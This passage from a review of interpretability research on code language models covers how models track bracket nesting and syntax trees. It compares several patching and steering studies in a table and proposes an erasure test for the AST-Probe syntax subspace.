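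Heads ranked by activation patching, the main comparison, worked about as well in the larger models but failed in most of the smaller ones. In Pythia-6.9B, either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to bring accuracy to about 100%, which shows clear redundancy. However, the training and test prompts differed only in the number to be printed, so the heads may respond to this template rather than to nesting in general. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), an earlier study of CodeLlama-7B, found heads that accurately track how many parentheses are already closed but don't always favor the right number of further ones.

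A language model's prediction that a bracket must close can be partly separate from its prediction of which type. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that a model gave `>` a probability of 0.547 after `< u , v`. Removing two small parts of the model's weight matrices lowered this to 0.046 and made other delimiters, such as `)`, more likely. The model still seemed to predict a closing bracket, but no longer the correct type. This result comes from a single prompt, so it is unclear how general the separation is.

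A model can also close brackets without following the syntax tree. The sparse Python model that Gao and colleagues studied estimates nesting depth from the density of opening brackets. They predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would cause an error, and the model did then close a flat list with `]]`. Python's parser ignores comments, so a model that relied on the syntax tree would not have made this mistake.

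### How close these experiments come to the syntax tree

The table lists what each of the main studies changed and what it compared the change with:

| Study | What the researchers changed | Output measured | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Components linked to the choice of language | Next token and generated code | Random sets of components |
| Abdelsalam and colleagues | One token's hidden state | Preference between two answers | Patching in both directions |
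| He and colleagues | One feature, in a worked example | Generated line | None reported |
| Tahimic and Cheng | One direction linked to correct code | Whether programs pass their tests | One unrelated feature |
| Lucchetti and Guha | The last token's hidden state | Predicted type | Random vectors |
| Jin and Rinard | Only the probe's training labels | Only the probe's accuracy | Probes trained on the real rules |
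| Ji and colleagues | Subspace for open brackets | Closing bracket | Random subspaces |
| Rai and colleagues | Strength of attention heads | Closing parentheses | Heads ranked by another method |

None of these studies erases or edits the subspace from which AST-Probe recovers a program's syntax tree, so they can't show whether that subspace affects the code a model generates, the programs a hallucination detector flags or the lines a localization method ranks first. The bracket experiments are direct evidence that some models use part of the tree when they generate text, but they don't cover operator precedence, indentation or detectors.

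The erasure test proposed for AST-Probe would involve the same choices that affected the search for language circuits. The number of dimensions to erase corresponds to the component limit, so researchers should repeat the test with subspaces of several sizes, including some much smaller than AST-Probe's.

If a detector can classify most of the test programs by their length or style, erasing syntax will have little effect, even if the detector uses syntax for harder cases. The test should therefore include pairs of programs that differ mainly in their syntax trees, like the two versions of the tax calculation.

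Finally, a single measure of the output can be misleading. In many of the steering experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the score moved towards the other language but the most likely token remained Python. This is another reason to record a detector's raw score as well as its decisions.
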